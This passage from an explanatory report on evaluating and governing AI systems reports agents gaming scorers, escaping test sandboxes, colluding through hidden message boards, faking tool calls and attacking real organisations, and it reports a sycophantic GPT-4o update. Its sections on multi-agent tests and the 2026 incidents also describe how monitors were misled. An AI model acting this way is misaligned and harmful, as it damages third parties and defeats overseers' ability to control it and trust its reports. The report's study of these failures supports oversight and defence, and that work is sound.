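| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which would have looked fairly safe in a test of one agent, and its weights did not change between the rows. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record).

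Some of the cheating did not depend on being in a team. When Vaid gave lone agents the sentence about how acceptance worked, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions for teams with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did. A single-agent test that included this sentence would have revealed that part of the problem, but not the jump to 94%, which required another agent's work. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let models see other agents' graded work.

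The experiments covered only one kind of task, and in most of them the experimenter planted the first cheat. Not every model went on to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure in Claude models. The researchers asked AI agents for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

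When writing programs to detect sepsis, a single agent running Mythos Preview mostly prioritized saving lives. A team of nine copies, with one managing and eight coding, produced programs whose detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap between the single agent and the team was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others lost 12 to 17. A developer couldn't have predicted either team result from the single-agent score, or the result on one task from the result on the other.

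Diffusion of responsibility appears to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Agents with one module each were less likely to run the whole program on real data, and when they noticed that it was missing patients, they more often treated the problem as somebody else's. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap between lone agents and teams disappeared. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

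Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. This fix changes the team rather than the model, so customers who build their own teams after release may not use it.

A developer can test M in the teams it expects customers to build, but the results may not carry over to other arrangements, and even the ranking of models may change. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. His own comparison of Claude and OpenAI models would suggest the opposite.

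## The 2026 safety tests that reached real companies

Vaid and Srinivasan studied agents that researchers had put in teams. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents separately when they began cooperating without permission, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Within about two weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each reported that a model under test had acted against real organisations. All of these were cybersecurity tests, run with some safeguards off to show the most a model could do.

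### From a training run to Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

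The behaviour had begun in training two months earlier. The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during a cyber test | An alert led responders to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
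| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI raised no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test; it found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

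In Hugging Face's systems, the agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to limited internal data.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, and the responders on 27 June had identified the message board. But the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed only after OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, which was a gate of sorts. However, the people who decided whether the repairs were enough were apparently not the ones who knew most about the agents' behaviour.

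OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the staff who investigated an alert let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

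Impossible tasks seem to have started it. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

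Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, which OpenAI's version did not do. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool the check they expected.

Some agents refused to join, and a few objected on the board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack soon took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. As in Vaid's experiments, testing one agent alone would have missed this. Because the agents cooperated, the test results also no longer showed what a single agent could do.

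The transcripts had become less reliable too. In about 7% of those examined, agents had faked tool calls, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious attempts, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Their investigation was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. Outsiders therefore still depend on OpenAI's own account of the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

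### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

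All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs of one test. It recognised each time that the system was real, but carried on.
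- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's reasoning had at first noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then settled on the view that everything was simulated.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic saw some reason for optimism in how it responded. Anthropic also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The tests, the targets and the evidence each model encountered all differed.

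A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September showed that the warning was justified. Anthropic reran the incidents from chosen points, editing the evidence in some of the reruns. The research model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

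For a fairer comparison, Anthropic also put several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result gives little indication of what they would do on the real internet.

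### Two explanations that moved closer together

The two companies at first explained their incidents differently. OpenAI blamed misaligned behaviour combined with weak isolation and missing safeguards. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because its models had used a connection left open by mistake and had been given false information about it.

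OpenAI's models did break through a barrier to get out, while Claude did not need to. But Anthropic's explanation also depended on the claim that Claude believed the internet was simulated, and the main evidence was that Claude had said so in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew that claim. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

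Training probably contributed to the incidents at both companies. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind its research model, and some of these attempts had earned rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model had done nothing as severe before this training. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

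Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. A good audit result for Mythos 5 was therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in that situation.

### The Meta and Moonshot cases

Less is established about Meta's case. In a Reuters report carried by The News as *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. A letter from the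 Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the model's name to Meta's own disclosure, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry, Meta had not publicly confirmed the name.

According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If so, one contractor's mistake gave models from two developers access to the internet. Developers that share a test supplier are exposed to the same faults, so one company's clean record with that supplier should give another little reassurance.

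The Moonshot case is different because none of the three accounts cited here describes a break-in at another organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports a claim by Frontier Security, an American firm, that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox. Moonshot did not immediately comment. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) says that the model found the test's answers on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and that AISI blamed the tester's configuration. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) also mentions a configuration flaw and records no direct harm. But Kimi K3's weights are public, so Moonshot can't require testers to contain it properly.

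### How likely a review was to see this coming

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a test of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of showing at least one such intrusion (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)³⁰⁰).

But four of the six runs came from one test, in which the fictional target shared a name with a real company. Counting each incident once gives 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000, and cuts the chance to about 0.6%. These figures would hold only if the risk were spread evenly, but it was concentrated in a few faulty tests. A reviewer running the test with the shared name might have seen several intrusions in a short time, but thousands of runs of properly sealed tests would have produced none.

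In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January and involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

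The rate was far higher in a single evaluation by UK AISI. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. These actions came from ten runs, or 8% of the total. Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and accounted for nine of the ten. In the most serious case, it invented people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

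At a rate of 8%, about 35 independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, the challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The large gap between AISI's rate and Anthropic's therefore reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models, and neither rate can be applied to ordinary use.

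### A gate before the test begins

A developer has to contain a model under test as if it already had the dangerous ability, even though many of the usual protections are off during testing. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding some of those protections, the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

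So the test needs its own gate before the first run. Anthropic now asks for most of what such a gate would require when outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before each evaluation, the organisations should check that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The prompt should forbid internet access instead of saying there is none, because if that is false, the model has a reason to think that real systems are fake. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

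The escape trial can't prove that a sandbox is secure, even if no agent escapes. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too, and the agents still found unknown flaws. By the 3/n rule, 300 failed escape attempts are still consistent with an escape rate of up to 1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that rate 20,000 agents would produce up to 200 escapes. The first agent to escape could also tell the others how.

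Testers therefore need to be able to stop a run in progress. In both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, general security monitoring raised the alert that ended the test, after detecting unusual account activity at OpenAI and unusual data transfers at AISI. Nobody was watching the agents' work as it happened. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

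OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's results show that this reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was also misled by the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitor, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught such behaviour when the company tested it on the incidents.

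Both developers also slowed their work. OpenAI paused part of its training, as described earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI is also writing rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which is the decision that went wrong on 7 July.

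Real attackers have the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model could do for them. AISI had left the connection open for this reason, and it admits that it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to allow only selected connections and to require a reason for granting any internet access. Anthropic will consider internet access for outside tests of unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

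Requiring every task to be solvable can also exclude tasks that would detect new abilities. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, or the next model may be the first to solve it. Testers can settle this by solving the task themselves first, but then the test can't go beyond what they know how to do. Impossible tasks are still useful for studying what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include one such task, a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution.

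## Ethical review: China's committees, Stanford's panel and the GPT-4o update

If M's developer wants to sell it as a companion for lonely teenagers, ethical reviewers have to judge whether a company should profit from a child's attachment to a machine, even if M has passed all its tests. They also consider who would be harmed if the product went wrong, and whether anyone has consulted those people. Teenagers would bear most of the harm while the company collected the subscriptions, and the developer may never have spoken to a teenager, a parent or a school.

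Most American universities have ethics boards, but these would probably not consider M. These institutional review boards protect people who take part in research, and under US government guidance they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that many boards therefore decline to review AI research that has no human participants, even if it could harm society.

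China requires a wider ethical review by law, and Stanford University requires one as a condition of some research grants. OpenAI had no ethical review panel when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but some of its testers had doubts of the kind such a panel might raise.

### China's committees

China's general rules on ethics in science took effect on 1 December 2023 and cover work ranging from animal experiments to algorithms. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation. Rules specific to AI followed, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates their consultation draft to 7 August 2025 and the final text to 20 March 2026. The ministry and nine other agencies announced it on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes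 a full unofficial translation.

The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no minimum model size or computing power. The person in charge of a project applies for review, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own project needs review.

Universities, companies and other organisations that do AI work must set up an ethics committee or, if they can't, pay an outside centre to do the review. Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, including some from other organisations. The AI measures also require experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A meeting needs at least five members, and at least two-thirds of those present must support a decision, so approval at a meeting of five takes four votes.

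The applicant submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a description of the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended users. The committee considers human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under well-being, it asks whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. M's tests did not answer this question about purpose. Under fairness, the committee looks for discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", such as delivery software that makes couriers work too hard. Nothing under the six headings requires the developer to consult the people its product will affect.

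The committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, approve it subject to changes, or refuse it. An applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts after the committee has approved them:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
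- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

A government body sets up the expert group, which has at least five specialists in the field as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee can't take part, and two-thirds of the whole group must approve. M would probably fall into the category for influence on public opinion because it is a general chatbot with a very large audience. But a project may skip the second review if it already goes through a registration or approval process that requires ethical compliance. The measures mention generative AI services as one area where this exemption can apply, so the outside experts may never review many of the most widely used chatbots.

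A refusal is binding. Under the 2023 rules, an organisation can be penalised if it goes ahead without approval, or if it starts a project on the list that has not passed both reviews. The committee can also suspend or end a project it has approved. It should normally re-examine approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list.

The committee's weakness is that it usually belongs to the organisation whose work it judges, which provides its staff, offices and money. The organisation must let it work independently, but a company's committee members would still find it hard to reject the company's most important product. Geopolitechs compares the continuing supervision to how governments regulate medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up reviews, but a drug company doesn't appoint the regulator that approves its drugs.

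China has only begun to test the system. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes a pilot that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026 and required each participating province to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. Three reviews can help officials improve the procedure, but they reveal little about how strict the experts are. If all three ended in approval, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 63%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule (1 − 0.37 = 0.63, where 0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The pilot's subject matter fits M well, since Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence on AI among the growing risks that led to it.

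### Stanford's panel

Research funders often ask applicants how their work will benefit society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that such criteria tend to mention only benefits, so applicants have little reason to raise possible harms. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, gives them a reason, because a major AI funding programme at the university releases grants only after applicants complete the review.

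Applicants write a short statement about the risks their research poses to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other parts of the world. They must also explain how the research design will reduce those risks. Stanford added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The funder first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two academics, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. It then makes a recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision.

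One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, which students the training data would represent, and what the system would learn if the researchers rewarded it for keeping students engaged over the long term. Such a tutor might concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The researchers promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the tutor on diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity. A tutor that neglected the weakest students could still have scored well on a benchmark of average learning.

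In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues, who include the panel's founders, surveyed the lead researchers on 35 small-grant projects, and 66% responded. Of those, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review had no influence on the projects that didn't respond, the share would fall to roughly 38% (0.58 × 0.66). People from outside the panel interviewed 16 of the lead researchers, and four could name a concrete change. One of the four was considering rebuilding a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six others were at too early a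 stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work.

The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure what the researchers thought beforehand, so it can't show how many would have made the same changes anyway. A few researchers had applied to the programme partly because of the review and were presumably more interested in ethics than most.

The changes also varied in how much protection they offered. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. The panel accepted a promise to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper the team published. That may influence other researchers, but it would not restrain an employer who later bought a version without those protections.

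The panel did more in a case involving software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons, and the panel encouraged them to go beyond the safeguards they had proposed. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, describes this case in a submission to the National Science Foundation. By then the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and the exclusion of affected communities from the work in 26%. The panel itself was open to the criticism about exclusion, because all its members in the first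 year were academics.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

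OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update passed review. OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked its safety and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

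Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well. The company later said this was "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

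The user trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter users could therefore be expected to do well in the trial. OpenAI suspects that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

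A panel that saw the training plan might have asked what the system would learn to do to earn its reward, as Stanford's panel asked about the AI tutors. That is easy to say in hindsight, but asking it doesn't require access to the finished model, so OpenAI could have done so before training began.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial and announce even subtle updates. These changes make it easier for staff to stop a bad update, but they don't give anyone outside the company a say in the decision.

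The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI has not published how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to six bad ones and 18 good ones, so an automatic veto would block three good updates for every bad one. Delaying each of the 24 for a week of further tests could still be well worth doing, and OpenAI had that option in April 2025.

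### Who sits, what they see and what they can stop

| | Chinese AI ethics committee | Stanford's panel | GPT-4o's expert testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least seven, with expertise in AI, ethics and law | Academics from nine departments; at least two read each proposal | Experienced model designers |
| Independence | Part of the organisation under review, with some outside members | Separate from the applicants and the funder, but at the same university | OpenAI employees |
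| Evidence | The project plan and risk assessment, then follow-up reports | The grant proposal and ethics statement | The trained model |
| Power | Can refuse, suspend or end a project | Can delay a grant and recommend against it | Could only advise |

A committee that reviews a plan can influence it before the developer has spent much money, but it has to rely on the developer's description of a system that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's testers could talk to the actual model, but only after training had fixed most of its behaviour and launch was close. M's developer would do better to have the same panel approve the plan before training and read samples of M's conversations before release. China's follow-up reviews could allow for this, but they can be up to a year apart, so a committee might first see M's behaviour long after the public did.

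None of the three groups was fully independent. Stanford keeps its first-round comments anonymous to avoid damaging relations between colleagues, which suggests that even academics with no stake in a project can feel pressure. A company's employees have more to lose, since they work for the people who decide whether to release the model.

### Whether panels agree and predict harm

The most direct way to find out whether panels agree is to give several of them the same project. Bernstein and colleagues thought such a study would help but had not yet done one. Their first year suggested that different panellists would be about equally worried by a given proposal, but not that they would worry about the same things. The evaluation also reports an average agreement score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but this measures how consistently two people sorted the written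 statements and comments into themes, not how much panellists agreed.

Indirect evidence comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. The others discussed technical matters and may never have considered the ethical problem, so this is weaker evidence than explicit disagreement would be. Still, it suggests that whether authors hear about a problem depends a good deal on who reviews their paper.

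If so, larger panels should miss less. Suppose one reviewer in four would notice a certain problem with M, and reviewers notice things independently. Two reviewers would both miss it 56% of the time (0.75²), and seven would all miss it 13% of the time (0.75⁷). Seven people with the same training would do worse, which is a practical reason to include lawyers, social scientists and people from the affected group. A shared list of questions could also help, such as the one in ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment.

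Nishi and colleagues also examined whether ethical criticism changes research. They found 446 ICLR submissions that were rejected or withdrawn after an ethics flag and later made public in a new version. In 217 of these, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by discussing harms at greater length. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%). Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

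The study may underestimate the effect of the flags because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned. Stanford's review probably does achieve more, since it happens earlier and controls funding. But its much better figure of 58% comes from researchers' own reports, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared the papers. Four of the 16 Stanford interviewees could name a concrete change, which is closer to the ICLR result.

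For M, this means that a promise made to a panel needs checking after the panel approves. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. A developer could likewise have to show each new panel what the last one objected to and how it responded.

None of this research tested whether the projects that worry panels most go on to cause the most harm. Stanford is well placed to test this, because its panel scored its concern about each proposal and supported all 41 in the first year. If projects that scored 5 turned out no more harmful than those that scored 1, that could mean either that the scores predict harm poorly or that the review worked, since the panel pressed the most worrying projects to change. To tell which, researchers would need to compare similar projects that did and did not go through review.

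Ethics panels may not all be equally competent. Liu Junrong, who heads a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, says that the ability of China's existing ethics committees is uneven and that their members can't be familiar with every new technology (Zhang 2026, *AI与伦理*, "AI and ethics"). Liu was talking mainly about medical research, where committees have had much longer to learn than those now being set up for AI.

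### What an approval is worth

Critics worry that ethics panels approve projects as a matter of routine. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, so its approval alone did not distinguish good projects from bad ones. The useful information was in the questions it asked and the changes it obtained. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects. One researcher who went through several rounds of comments said the last round felt like "busy work" because the panel's questions were not going to change the research.

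Giving a panel more power would not necessarily solve this. A medical researcher at Stanford questioned how much authority the panel should have, since it would not take the blame if a project it approved caused harm. Some engineers feared that a panel with a veto would block research on the dangerous subjects that most need study. Still, 11 of the 16 interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, and five of them stressed that it should first try to help the applicants improve it.

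The argument for panels is strongest for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Stanford's panellists found such problems in most of the small proposals, and the process required applicants to write about a page and take part in some discussion. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o that had not shown up in its automated tests or user trial. M's developer would have good reason to put the companion product before a panel and take the panel's questions seriously. But if the developer then cited the panel's approval as evidence that M was safe for teenagers, it would be claiming that the panel's judgments were accurate, which nobody has measured.

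### The welfare of the model

Some developers have begun to consider whether a model itself could be harmed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a welfare assessment of which tasks the model preferred or avoided and when it appeared distressed. Anthropic was deeply uncertain whether its models have any welfare.

Results like these are hard to interpret because training shapes how a model talks about itself. A developer could train M to sound contented, which would improve its answers in a welfare interview without making M any better off. Testers also can't run the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends for red-teaming, because they have no model they know is suffering.

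China's six headings for reviewing AI projects don't include the interests of the AI. But the country's 2023 rules require committees to consider the welfare of laboratory animals and to check that researchers use as few as they can. Ethics panels therefore already have experience protecting subjects that can't consent, though the evidence of a capacity to suffer is far stronger for animals than for AI. Developers can take small precautions while the question remains open. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user.

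## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The US and British governments both test some advanced models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. Neither government's testers can block a model's release, whatever they find. However, the US government has other ways of stopping a model, and it used one in June 2026.

### What the executive order sets up

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested developers' models for the federal government on a voluntary basis, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that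 these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency for electronic spying and code-breaking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). If M's developer decides to take part, it first asks the government whether M is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials then run M through a classified benchmark developed by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). After consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, the NSA's director decides whether M qualifies.

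If M qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing M to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and could use M to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His AI adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying new models, which is true only if a developer would have spent the month on its own checks anyway.

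Thirty days is also a maximum, so unless the detailed rules set a minimum, a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from a policy institute, Theo Bearman argues that testers need the full period and that longer would be better, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also wants clear expectations about what a company must do with the findings before it releases the model. The order sets no such expectations, so if the NSA found on day 29 that M could break into well-defended banks, the developer could still give M to its partners on day 31.

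### How voluntary the scheme is

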